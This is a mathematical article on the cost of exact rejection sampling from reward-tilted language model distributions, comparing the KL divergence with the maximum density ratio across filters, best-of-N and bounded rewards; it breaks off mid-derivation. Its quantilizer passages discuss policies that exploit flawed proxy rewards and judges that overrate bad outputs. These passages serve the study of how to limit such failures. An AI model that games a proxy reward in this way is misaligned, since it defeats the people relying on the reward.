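# Acceptance Rate of Exact Rejection Sampling from Reward-Tilted Language Model Distributions

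## How exact rejection sampling works and what sets its cost

Rejection sampling draws from one probability distribution by drawing from another and discarding some of the draws. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace it to John von Neumann's 1951 work and note that his original version is still popular. A language model usually gives a different response each time it runs on the same prompt. A reward function, which may be a second network trained on human preferences or a program that checks an answer, scores each response. The sampler keeps each response with a probability that rises with its score, and runs the model again whenever it discards one. If those probabilities have the right form, the kept responses follow exactly the distribution that someone tuning the model on the same reward would aim for, without any change to the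 model's weights.

Every response the sampler discards still takes a full generation and a reward evaluation. The acceptance rate is the fraction of draws that the sampler keeps, and its inverse is the expected number of draws per kept response. At a rate of 1%, the sampler generates a hundred responses on average for each one it keeps. For an exact sampler with the best possible settings, the expected number of draws per kept response equals the largest ratio, over all responses, of the probability under the target distribution to the probability under the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more familiar measure of the distance between distributions, gives only a lower bound on this number, and the bound can be too low by an arbitrarily large factor.

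Everything below assumes a fixed prompt. The base model, π0, is the unmodified language model treated as a probability distribution over whole responses, so π0(y) is the probability that one run produces the response y.

### The distribution to sample from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to tune a language model on people's preferences, starts from π0 and looks for a distribution π that earns high rewards without moving far from where it began. Its objective is to maximise

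E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of responses from π. KL(π ‖ π0) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π0(y)), with natural logarithms, so that its unit is the nat. The positive number β, the temperature, sets the price of departing from the base model. (It has nothing to do with the "temperature" setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next word.)

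Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, where they write η for β. A policy that only maximises the reward is typically deterministic, so it loses diversity, and it exploits errors in the reward. In their example, a policy that maximises a "safety reward" tends to avoid answering at all.

The objective has a closed-form solution, the tilted target:

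π_β(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the base model. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) contains a short proof, which amounts to solving the definition of π_β for the reward. That gives r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

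β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

Only the last term depends on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so π = π_β is the unique maximiser and the maximum value is β log Z.

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) treats the base model as a prior and exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that a human prefers the response. The tilted target π_β is then the posterior, the distribution of responses given that a human prefers them. As the temperature β grows, π_β approaches the base model, and as β goes to 0, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward.

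For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, one curt, one adequate and one excellent, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1. Then Z = 0.6 + 0.3 · 2.718 + 0.1 · 7.389 = 2.154, and the target gives the three responses probabilities of 27.85%, 37.85% and 34.30%. The objective is 0.5 for the base model, which has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, and 2 − log 10 = −0.30 for a model that always returns the excellent response. For the tilted target it is log Z = 0.77, higher than for any other distribution over the three responses.

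### The algorithm, and why it is exact

The sampler needs a number B that is at least as large as the reward of every response that the base model can produce. Then it repeats three steps:

1. Draw a response y from π0.
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If u < exp((r(y) − B)/β), return y and stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Because r(y) never exceeds B, the exponential in step 3 lies between 0 and 1, so it can be used as a probability. If the rewards have no upper bound, no valid B exists and this form of the method does not work.

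The proof of exactness takes a few lines. A single pass draws y and keeps it with probability π0(y) · exp((r(y) − B)/β). By the definition of the target, π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) = Z · π_β(y), so this probability equals

a · π_β(y), with a = Z · exp(−B/β).

Summing over all responses shows that a is the probability that a pass ends in acceptance. For the sampler to return y on pass n, the first n − 1 passes must all fail. The passes are independent, so the probability is (1 − a)^(n−1) · a · π_β(y), and summing over n gives exactly π_β(y). Because this formula is the product of a factor that depends only on n and one that depends only on y, the number of passes is independent of the response returned. A response accepted after two hundred failures has the same distribution as one accepted on the first pass.

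There are two ways to see why this should work. In the Bayesian reading, exp((r(y) − B)/β) is the probability of an event. The sampler simulates that event for each draw and keeps the draw only if the event occurs, which is conditioning on that event. The second way is to rewrite the test in step 3 as r(y) > B + β log u. Because −β log u is exponentially distributed with mean β, the sampler accepts a draw when its reward exceeds a random threshold that is on average β below the bound B. At low temperature, the threshold is usually close to B.

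The three steps do not use Z, which is a sum over far too many possible responses to enumerate. Exact sampling by this route is hard because the acceptance rate is low and a valid B is needed. Faria and Smith correctly call computing Z intractable, but they also call exact sampling from the target intractable, and turn to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach the target only in the limit of many steps. *Q-Probe* (2024) gives the same sampler, also without Z, using a known constant at least as large as every exp(r/β). The method it proposes in practice draws a fixed number k of responses, instead of looping until one is accepted, and picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This makes the running time predictable, but the result only approximately follows the target for any finite k.

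Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, and Xiong and colleagues point out that much of the language-model literature uses "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N has no random acceptance step and does not in general produce the tilted target distribution.

### The acceptance rate

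By the proof above, the acceptance rate is a = Z · exp(−B/β), which equals the base-model average of exp((r − B)/β). The expected number of draws per kept response is 1/a = exp(B/β)/Z.

The smallest valid B is the reward ceiling r_max, the highest reward of any response the base model can produce. With B = r_max, the expected number of draws is exp(r_max/β)/Z. This is the largest density ratio of any response. The density ratio of a response y is its target probability divided by its base probability, which equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z and is therefore largest for the response with the highest reward.

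Liu and colleagues prove the acceptance rate for a closely related sampler that collects several distinct responses from a language model to use as training data. Their theorem gives the expected rate as the base-model average of exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. The general result is older and does not depend on rewards. In the textbook algorithm, the user supplies an envelope constant M, an upper bound on the density ratio, and the sampler accepts y with probability equal to the ratio divided by M. Block and Polyanskiy note that each draw is then accepted with probability 1/M. For the tilted target, M is exp(B/β)/Z, so dividing the ratio by M cancels Z and gives the rule in step 3.

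Here is the toy case again, with B = r_max = 2:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Keep probability | Kept out of 10,000 draws | Target probability | Density ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.135 | 812 | 27.85% | 0.46 |
| Adequate | 0.3 | 1 | 0.368 | 1,104 | 37.85% | 1.26 |
| Excellent | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 34.30% | 3.43 |

The sampler keeps 2,916 of the 10,000 draws, an acceptance rate of 0.292, so it needs 3.43 draws on average for each response it returns. This average must equal the largest density ratio in the table, which is the ratio for excellent responses. They make up 34.3% of the target distribution but only 10% of the base model's draws. The sampler can't produce more of them, so it keeps them all and rejects other draws until excellent responses make up 34.3% of what remains. At that point, 29.2% of all draws are left.

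*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which applies the acceptance rule to short segments of text instead of whole responses, gives the expected number of rejections as the maximum of exp(r/β), without dividing by Z. In the toy case this is 7.39, more than twice the true 3.43 draws. The formula cannot be right in general, because adding 10 to every reward in the toy case would multiply it by about 22,000 without changing the sampler's behaviour. The bound would also rise by 10, and step 3 depends only on the difference between the reward and the bound. Dividing by Z corrects the formula, because Z grows by the same factor. The paper writes the target at that point as π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) with no normalising constant, and its formula does give the expected number of draws when Z happens to equal 1. The constant in *Q-Probe* bounds exp(r/β)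 and not the density ratio, so it needs the same correction before it can be used as a running time.

The maximum reward r_max is often unknown, so the user picks a B that is safely high. The output stays exact, because the proof holds for every valid B, but the expected number of draws grows by a factor of exp((B − r_max)/β). In the toy case, B = 3 raises the average from 3.43 draws to 9.32. The excess is divided by the temperature β, so a B that is one point of reward too high multiplies the expected number of draws by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If B is too low, the output is no longer exact. With B = 1, the excellent response would need a keep probability above 1. The sampler can only keep it every time, so its share of the output drops to 16% from the 34% that the target requires.

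The number of draws varies widely between runs. The proof shows that it follows a geometric distribution, so the probability of needing more than n draws is (1 − a)^n, where a is the acceptance rate. When the mean is large, the median is about 0.69 (ln 2) times the mean, and about one run in twenty takes more than three times the mean. With a mean of 1,000 draws, for example, half of all runs finish within 693. In the toy case, the median is 3 draws.

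Block and Polyanskiy's rule is that M · log(1/δ) draws are enough to get at least one acceptance with probability 1 − δ. With M = 3.43 and δ = 1%, the rule gives 16 draws, though 14 are enough by the geometric formula. Since the draws are independent, a user can generate them in parallel batches, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the average number of draws needed.

Rejection sampling is no longer exact if the number of draws is capped. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses a capped sampler, mainly as an intermediate step in its analysis. The sampler makes at most N attempts and, if all of them fail, returns a fresh draw from the base model. If M bounds the density ratio, the output distribution is a mixture of the base model, with weight (1 − 1/M)^N, and the target, with the remaining weight. In the toy case with ten attempts, the base model's weight is 3.2%.

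### Why the KL divergence understates the cost

In the toy case, exp(KL) underestimates the number of draws needed per accepted sample. The KL divergence of the target from the base model, which the objective penalises, is 0.297 nats. Its exponential is 1.35, but sampling takes 3.43 draws on average.

Both numbers belong to one family. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define the Rényi divergence of order α, for positive α other than 1, as

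D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_y P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1−α).

The order α controls how much weight the sum gives to outcomes where P is large relative to Q. The formula divides by zero at order 1, so van Erven and Harremoës define the divergence there as a limit, which equals the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, the limit is the maximum-ratio divergence D∞, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio P(y)/Q(y). With the tightest valid bound, the expected number of draws is therefore exp(D∞).

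Sharma, Kumar and Rai (2019), in *Refined α-Divergence Variational Inference via Rejection Sampling*, state this link in general form, with D∞ as the logarithm of the best possible envelope constant and that constant as the expected number of iterations. Readers should check for the logarithm in other statements of the identity, since Block and Polyanskiy at one point set D∞ equal to the largest ratio itself, which is exp(D∞) under the usual definition.

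For tilts the whole family has a closed form. Write Z(s) for the base-model average of exp(s · r), so that the normalising constant is Z(1/β). The density ratio of the target to the base model is exp(r/β)/Z(1/β). The sum in the definition is the base-model average of this ratio raised to the power α, which is Z(α/β)/Z(1/β)^α. Therefore

D_α = [log Z(α/β) − α · log Z(1/β)] / (α − 1).

As α grows, the responses with the top reward come to dominate the average Z(α/β). If the base model gives those responses a total probability p, then Z(α/β) lies between p · exp(α · r_max/β) and exp(α · r_max/β), so its logarithm is α · r_max/β plus a term no larger in size than log(1/p). Division by α − 1 wipes out that term, and the limit is

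D∞ = r_max/β − log Z(1/β),

which is the logarithm of the expected number of draws found above. The probability p has dropped out of the limit: however rarely the base model produces its best-scoring response, that response sets D∞. Its rarity still counts in Z, but there it counts alongside every other response.

In the toy case the Rényi divergence is 0.297 at order 1, 0.578 at order 2, 1.114 at order 10 and 1.232 in the limit of infinite order. The exponentials of these values are 1.35, 1.78, 3.05 and 3.43. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. Sharma and colleagues conclude that, for samplers, a divergence of any finite order is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the envelope constant.

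For KL and D∞ no such theorem is necessary. KL is the average of the log ratio over the target, D∞ is its maximum, and an average cannot exceed a maximum. For a tilt it is even possible to say by how much they differ. The log ratio of a response is r(y)/β − log Z, so the KL divergence is the target's mean reward divided by β, minus log Z. Subtracting this from D∞ cancels log Z and leaves

D∞ − KL = (r_max − mean reward under the target) / β.

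The expected number of draws is thus exp(KL) multiplied by the exponential of the gap between the reward ceiling and the target's mean reward, measured in units of temperature. In the toy case, the target's mean reward is 1.064, which is 0.936 below the ceiling, so the expected number of draws is 1.346 × exp(0.936) = 1.346 × 2.549 = 3.43. If B is loose, the gap runs from the mean reward up to B instead of r_max, so slack in the bound multiplies the expected number of draws by the same factor as an equal gap between r_max and the mean reward.

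This decomposition also shows how exp(KL) can badly underestimate the expected number of samples. The extra factor depends on how far the ceiling lies above the rewards that the target typically produces, so a ceiling that the target almost never reaches can greatly increase that number while barely changing the KL divergence. The factor equals 1 only if the target's mean reward equals its maximum. With finite rewards and a positive temperature, every response keeps some probability under the tilt, so this happens only when all rewards are equal and there is no tilt. More generally, Van Erven and Harremoës show that when the Rényi divergences are finite, those of all orders are equal exactly when the target is the base model conditioned on some event, as with a filter that keeps certain responses and discards the rest.

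## Filters, top fractions and best-of-N, where exp(KL) is right or nearly right

Such a filter is the simplest target for a rejection sampler. Suppose a program tests each response, for instance by running the code in it, and the base model passes with probability p. The target is the base model conditioned on passing. Failing responses get probability zero, and passing responses keep their proportions to one another. The passing responses had a total probability of p and now need a total of 1, so each becomes 1/p times as likely. Every response that the target can produce has this same density ratio, so the average of its logarithm is also the maximum:

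KL = D∞ = −log p.

The sampler keeps every response that passes the filter, so it needs an average of 1/p draws per kept response, where p is the base model's pass rate. This is exactly exp(KL). If the base model passes 2% of the time, the KL divergence is 3.91 nats and the sampler makes an average of 50 draws per kept response. The filter is a reward tilt with a reward of 0 for passing and minus infinity for failing, so the temperature doesn't matter. With a finite penalty for failing, the target distribution would include some failing responses.

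Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call the conditioned base model the gold model, because it is the closest to the base model of all distributions that always pass. The proof is one line. On passing responses, the base probability is p times the gold probability, so any distribution π that always passes satisfies

KL(π ‖ π0) = KL(π ‖ gold) + log(1/p),

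and the first term on the right is zero only for the gold model itself.

When the test only forbids a word, blocking that word at each step and letting the model choose among the others gives a different distribution from rejection sampling. Suppose a model starts its reply in one of two ways with equal probability, and uses the forbidden word nine times out of ten after the first opening and never after the second. Among the replies that pass, only 9% have the first opening (0.05 out of 0.55). With blocking, the first opening still appears half the time. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there are language models and easily checked tests for which no efficient model that writes one token at a time can match the gold model, which is the original model conditioned on passing the test. In such cases, repeated draws can sample exactly from a distribution that fine-tuning cannot reproduce.

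Filters are the only targets for which exp(KL) equals the expected number of draws, because equality requires the density ratio to be a constant c on some set of responses and zero elsewhere. The target probabilities on that set must sum to 1, so c is 1 divided by the set's base probability.

### Filters and the loss per token

The usual score for a language model on a test text is its loss per token, the average of minus the log probability that it gives to each token (a word or a piece of one). A filter that discards most of a model's output can leave this score almost unchanged. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, analyse a filter that always keeps a text that passes and keeps a failing text with a small probability ε, so that the loop cannot run forever. The filtered model gives a text y the probability π0(y) · c(y) / A, where c(y) is 1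 or ε and A is the acceptance rate. Since A is at most 1, no text falls below ε times its base probability. On a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

−ln(ε)/n.

For ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the bound is 0.046 nats, compared with a loss of 2.40 for the unfiltered model on ordinary web text. The bound depends weakly on ε and only doubles when ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸.

The bound −ln(ε)/n does not hold if ε is read as the fraction of texts that a hard filter keeps. Such a filter never keeps a failing text, so the loss on a failing text is infinite, while the loss on a passing text falls by ln(1/ε)/n per token. For a hard filter, −ln(ε)/n is the KL divergence from the base model per token. A filter that keeps 1% of 100-token responses has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, or 0.046 nats per token, and the sampler needs 100 draws on average for each response. A per-token figure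 therefore has to be multiplied by the length before taking the exponential.

Welbl and colleagues derived the bound to warn that the loss can be a poor measure of bias. They give the example of a toxicity classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors. A filter built on it could remove nearly all such text from the output while barely raising the loss per token on that text. With ε = 10⁻⁸, they measured the loss on sentences about people of different genders and ethnicities. The three looser toxicity thresholds raised it by at most 0.05 nats per token, and the strictest by at most 0.30. They note that some prompts could take 10⁸ generations with this ε, which is why their working filter stops after four draws and returns the least toxic one.

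### Top fractions and the cap on bad events

A filter can also accept a response if it ranks among the best fraction q of the base model's responses, rather than if it reaches a fixed pass mark. AI safety researchers call this a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her argument. An agent that maximises a utility function may do damage that the function doesn't measure, such as crashing the stock market to make money. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, so it stays closer to ordinary behaviour.

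With a language model as the base distribution, a user can estimate the threshold reward for the top fraction q from a first batch of draws, then sample until a response exceeds it. The second step takes 1/q draws on average, which is ten for the top 10% and a hundred for the top 1%. An error in the threshold changes q, but the output still follows exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on exceeding that threshold. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* criticizes the method for needing a lot of computation relative to the advantage it brings.

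Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact definition. Responses above the threshold get their base probability divided by q, the response at the threshold gets whatever probability remains, and the rest get zero. The density ratio is therefore 1/q for every response the target can produce, except the one at the threshold, where it can be lower. With a language model, that response normally has a tiny probability, so exp(KL) is right for practical purposes. The exception matters in the toy case with q = 0.292, where the excellent response gets 34.3% of the target and the adequate one gets 65.7%, with density ratios of 3.43 and 2.19. The sampler needs 3.43 draws on average, while exp(KL) is 2.55.

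At that value of q, sampling the top fraction takes the same expected number of draws as sampling the tilted target from the toy case, but its mean reward is 1.34, against 1.06 for the tilt. In general, no target that an exact rejection sampler can draw from the base model in 1/q expected draws has a higher mean reward than the top fraction q. The number of draws limits every density ratio to 1/q, and mean reward is highest when the highest-scoring responses get the full ratio until the total probability reaches one. The top fraction has a larger KL divergence, 0.94 nats against 0.30 for the tilt, so the best target depends on whether the limit is on draws or on KL divergence.

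The interest of quantilizers for safety comes from the same limit. If no response becomes more than M times as likely, then no set of responses does either, because the probability of a set is the sum over its members. For any event, then,

target probability ≤ M · base probability.

For every target, an event is at most M = exp(D∞) times as likely as it is under the base model. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that D∞ is the logarithm of the largest such ratio over all events, so no smaller cap is valid. M is therefore both the expected number of draws per accepted sample and the largest factor by which the probability of a bad event can increase. If an exact sampler with a valid bound B accepts 1% of its draws, no failure, including kinds that nobody has thought to test for, is more than about 100 times as likely as it was in the base model.

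A small KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1.2%, and scaling down the probabilities of all other responses evenly, gives a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.1 nats. But the event becomes about 12,000 times as likely, so an exact rejection sampler would need about 12,000 draws per accepted sample.

For quantilizers, the cap extends to costs of any size. MIRI reports that Taylor showed a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when it samples from the top 10%, and at most 100 times when it samples from the top 1%. Carey states the result for a proxy reward plus an unmeasured part that is never positive. If the unmeasured part averages at least −k under the base distribution, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q has true performance of at least its average proxy reward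 minus k/q.

A quantilizer's guarantee requires the unmeasured part never to be positive, or at least to have an upper limit. Without one, the base distribution's average harm might be small only because large benefits offset large harms, and selecting on the proxy can throw away the benefits and keep the harms. Carey proves that a quantilizer then has no guarantee. The base distribution also has to be safe enough. If the base model causes a harm one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with a cap of 100 could cause it up to 10% of the time. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. The caps multiply in these games, so ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, allow a sequence to become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

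The experimental support is mixed. Carey compared quantilizers with imitation of human demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on a flawed proxy reward, in two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three and did worse than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat imitation in only one task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the best demonstrations, so the cap of 1/q held only approximately.

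### Best-of-N

For best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N draws, assume that no two responses have the same reward, and let F be a response's rank as a fraction, meaning the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores no higher. A response wins if it comes up in one of the N places and the other N − 1 draws all score lower, so its density ratio is

N · F^(N−1).

The ratio reaches its maximum, N, at the best response, where F = 1. Even with ties, best-of-N cannot make any event more than N times as likely, because the event can only occur in the output if it occurred in one of the N draws.

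For the KL divergence, note that F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the response comes from the base model. Under best-of-N it has density N · F^(N−1), and the average of log F is −1/N. The average log ratio is therefore

KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) states this formula as an upper bound and credits it to earlier work by Beirami and colleagues and by Mroueh. A real model has a finite set of responses, each with some probability, so the ratios are slightly less extreme than the formula assumes. The difference is negligible when every response is improbable.

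The exponential of the KL divergence is N · exp(−(N−1)/N), which is too low by a factor that never reaches e:

| N | KL (nats) | exp(KL) | Largest density ratio | Factor by which exp(KL) is too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 6.3 | 16 | 2.55 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 47.5 | 128 | 2.70 |

A rejection sampler for the best-of-N distribution would keep each response with probability F^(N−1) and need N draws on average. This saves no draws over running best-of-N directly, which always takes exactly N, and it also requires knowing F.

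Best-of-N is the tilted target for the reward log F at temperature β = 1/(N − 1), because F^(N−1) = exp((N − 1) · log F). Its normalising constant is 1/N. The reward has a maximum of 0, reached by the best response, but no lower bound, because log F goes to minus infinity for the worst responses. The target's mean reward is −1/N, so the gap between the maximum and the mean, divided by β, is (N − 1)/N. This ratio appears in the exponent of the formula for exp(KL).

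So an exact sampler can need only a modest number of draws even though its reward is unbounded below. With N = 16, it accepts a median response about 3 times in 100,000 and a first-percentile response once in 10³⁰. In practice it rejects both, and each uses one draw. Making a bad response worse can raise the expected number of draws only by removing the response's remaining contribution to Z. If a group of responses has a share s of the target, lowering their rewards without limit multiplies the expected draws by at most 1/(1 − s). In the toy case, the curt response has a share of 27.85%. Lowering its reward from 0 to −1,000 raises the average from 3.43 draws to 4.75, and lowering it to −1,000,000 would add nothing further. There is no such limit for responses with rewards above the rest of the distribution, because the highest reward sets the bound B.

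Tilting by log F differs from tilting by the original reward. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so squaring positive rewards or multiplying them by ten leaves its output unchanged, but either change would alter the tilted target at a fixed temperature. In the toy case, no N gives the tilted target, because matching its share of curt responses would require N = 2.5 and matching its share of excellent ones would require N = 4.

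Best-of-N and the tilted distribution are close for some rewards. If the reward is the rank F itself, then log F is nearly F − 1 close to the top, and best-of-16 resembles the tilt by F at β = 1/15. An exact sampler for that tilt needs 15 draws on average, while best-of-16 uses 16. The practical method in *Q-Probe*, which Aminian and colleagues study under the name soft best-of-N, becomes ordinary best-of-N as β goes to 0 with N fixed, and approaches the tilted distribution as N grows with β fixed.

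Papers often call best-of-N "rejection sampling", so a reported 16 draws per prompt may just be the N the researchers chose. In that case, it can't be used to estimate the acceptance rate for the tilted target on the same reward.

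## A bounded reward with a rare high score, from weak to strong tilt

For filters, exp(KL) gives the expected number of draws exactly, and for best-of-N it is too low by a factor of less than e. It can be less accurate even for a reward with only two values at a finite temperature. Suppose a program rewards a response with 1 if it solves a hard problem and 0 otherwise, and the base model solves the problem once in a million runs, so p = 0.000001. The user wants exact samples from the tilted target and sets the bound B to 1, the maximum reward.

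Failures contribute 1 − p to the normalising constant and solutions contribute p · exp(1/β), so

Z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β),

and the expected number of draws is exp(1/β)/Z. Let t be the solutions' share of the target, t = p · exp(1/β)/Z. The expected number of draws is then simply t/p, the factor by which the tilt raises the probability of a solution. The target's mean reward is also t, so KL = t/β − log Z.

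The acceptance rate is the same whether the base model has one way of solving the problem or thousands, as long as their total probability is p. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) studies the same sampler as a model of a decision-maker with limited capacity to search, and shows that splitting an option into finer ones leaves the acceptance rate unchanged.

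| 1/β | Failures kept per million draws | Solutions' share of the target | Expected draws | exp(KL) | Factor by which exp(KL) is too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6,738 | 0.015% | 148 | 1.0006 | 148 |
| 10 | 45.4 | 2.2% | 21,552 | 1.21 | 17,800 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 76.6% | 766,000 | 22,800 | 34 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 99.8% | 998,000 | 958,000 | 1.04 |
| limit | 0 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

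A million draws contain one solution on average, and the sampler always keeps it. The temperature determines how many failures it also keeps. At 1/β = 5, it keeps 0.67% of them, so it needs about 148 draws per response. More than 99.9% of the responses it returns are still failures, in the same proportions as the base model produces them. As in the toy case, the rejections only raise the share of top-scoring responses, here to 148 times its base value. Ignoring the solutions would take one draw per response and change only 0.015% of the output. A greedy sampler, which accepts as much as it can on every draw, would usually stop after one draw here, but it needs the same number of draws on average.

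### Why the gap opens and closes

With two reward values, the KL divergence is that of one biased coin from another, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out:

KL = t · log(t/p) + (1 − t) · log((1 − t)/(1 − p)).

The logarithm in the left-hand term is D∞, the log of the expected number of draws. In the KL divergence, this logarithm is weighted by t, the solutions' share of the target. At 1/β = 10, D∞ is 9.98 nats and solutions make up 2.2% of the target, so they contribute 0.215 nats. Failures are slightly less likely than under the base model, which subtracts 0.021 and leaves a KL divergence of 0.194 nats. As the tilt gets stronger, t approaches 1 and the KL divergence approaches D∞. Dymetman proves that the target approaches the base model conditioned on success as β goes to 0. This limit is a filter, the only kind of target for which exp(KL) exactly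 equals the expected number of draws.

Between weak and strong tilt, exp(KL) underestimates the number of draws by a factor of exp((1 − t)/β), by the formula for D∞ − KL. Raising 1/β increases this exponent directly but also increases t, which reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the factor is largest when t = β. When p is one in a million, this happens at 1/β = 11.47. Solutions then make up 8.7% of the target, and the sampler needs about 87,200 draws, while exp(KL) is 2.5, which is too small by a factor of about 35,000.

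The shortfall at this worst point has no upper limit. At t = β, the KL divergence is 1 − log Z, which is less than 1 nat, so exp(KL) stays below e for every p. The expected number of draws there is β/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. When p is one in a trillion, the expected number of draws is about 16 billion times exp(KL).

The high score in the example could just as well be a mistake. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a base model that gives bad outputs with a small probability ε, and a judge (a cheap stand-in for human reviewers) that wrongly scores them above good ones by a margin γ. The true reward of a bad output is −1. Bad outputs make up half of the tilted target when

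1/β = log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ,

which is 13.8 for ε = 0.000001 and γ = 1. At that temperature an exact sampler needs 500,000 draws per response, while exp(KL) is 500. On samples from the base model, the judge looks excellent, with a mean squared error of ε(1 + γ)², or 0.000004. Dandapanthula and colleagues also show that finding the fault by labelling base-model samples is expensive. If people can correct the judge only on outputs they have labelled, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

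### Two upper bounds for any bounded reward

The same reasoning extends to any reward that lies between a minimum r_min and a maximum r_max. With the tightest valid bound, the acceptance rate is the base-model average of exp(−(r_max − r)/β), and there are two simple ways to show that this average cannot be too small. No response contributes a value below exp(−(r_max − r_min)/β), so

expected draws ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β).

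The responses at the ceiling contribute a value of 1 each. If the base model gives them a total probability p_max, the average is at least p_max, and

expected draws ≤ 1/p_max.

The range bound is nearly exact when almost all base responses have the minimum reward and the tilt is still too weak for the ceiling responses to matter, as in the first two rows of the table. The ceiling bound is nearly exact once the ceiling responses dominate the target. For the 0/1 reward, the acceptance rate is exactly p + (1 − p) · exp(−1/β), where the first term corresponds to the ceiling bound and the second to the range bound. The smaller bound is therefore never more than twice the true number of draws. It is furthest off at 1/β = 13.8, where both bounds are about a million draws and the sampler needs about 500,000.

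With more than two reward values, both bounds can be loose. In the toy case, the curt, adequate and excellent responses have a reward range of 2, and the excellent response has a base probability of 0.1, so at β = 1 the bounds are 7.39 and 10 draws. The sampler needs 3.43 draws on average, because adequate responses are also accepted fairly often.

The ceiling bound is almost useless for a reward model that gives every response a slightly different score, because the single best response may have a base probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Counting the responses near the ceiling as well fixes this. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, bound Z from below by the base probability p_ξ of all responses within ξ of the ceiling. They use the inequality to bound a KL divergence, but it also gives

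expected draws ≤ exp(ξ/β)/p_ξ

for every ξ. If 1% of base responses score within 0.1 of the ceiling and β = 0.1, the sampler needs at most 272 draws, however rare the very best response is.

Papers that analyse rejection sampling often give only the range bound. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider a reward between −B₀ and B₀ and run the acceptance test at every step of generation. They bound the number of proposals per step by exp(2B₀/β) and conclude that exact rejection sampling is computationally infeasible at low temperature. Dandapanthula and colleagues use a rejection sampler to choose outputs for human labelling. It draws from a model already tuned on the judge and favours outputs that this model rarely produces, by at most a factor of exp(S/β), where S limits how much the judge's error can vary between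 outputs. The number of draws has the same bound, and when it is large they suggest fine-tuning a model to produce the outputs instead.

For a sampler that tests whole responses, the range bound can greatly overestimate the expected number of draws at low temperature, because that number levels off near 1/p_max. It levels off only if B exactly equals the maximum reward. With B = 1.1 in the one-in-a-million example, the sampler needs on average 7.4 million draws instead of 998,000 at 1/β = 20, and 55 million instead of a million at 1/β = 40.

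Slack can also arise without any error by the user. Suppose the base model can never solve a problem. Every response then has a reward of 0, so the target equals the base model, and one draw would be enough with B = 0. A user who knows only that rewards are 0 or 1 has to set B = 1, and at 1/β = 20 the sampler then needs 485 million draws on average to return one incorrect response. That is almost 500 times as many as it would need if the model solved the problem once in a million attempts.

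### How the cost moves with the temperature

We can compare the two divergences at all temperatures by treating log Z as a function of the tilt strength s = 1/β. Its first derivative is the base-model average of r · exp(s · r), divided by Z, which equals the target's mean reward m. Its second derivative is the target's reward variance V. The second result is a case of a general rule. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states that, as s increases, the mean of any quantity measured on responses changes under the target at a rate equal to the quantity's covariance with the reward.

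Since D∞ = s · r_max − log Z and KL = s · m − log Z, the derivatives are

d D∞/ds = r_max − m,

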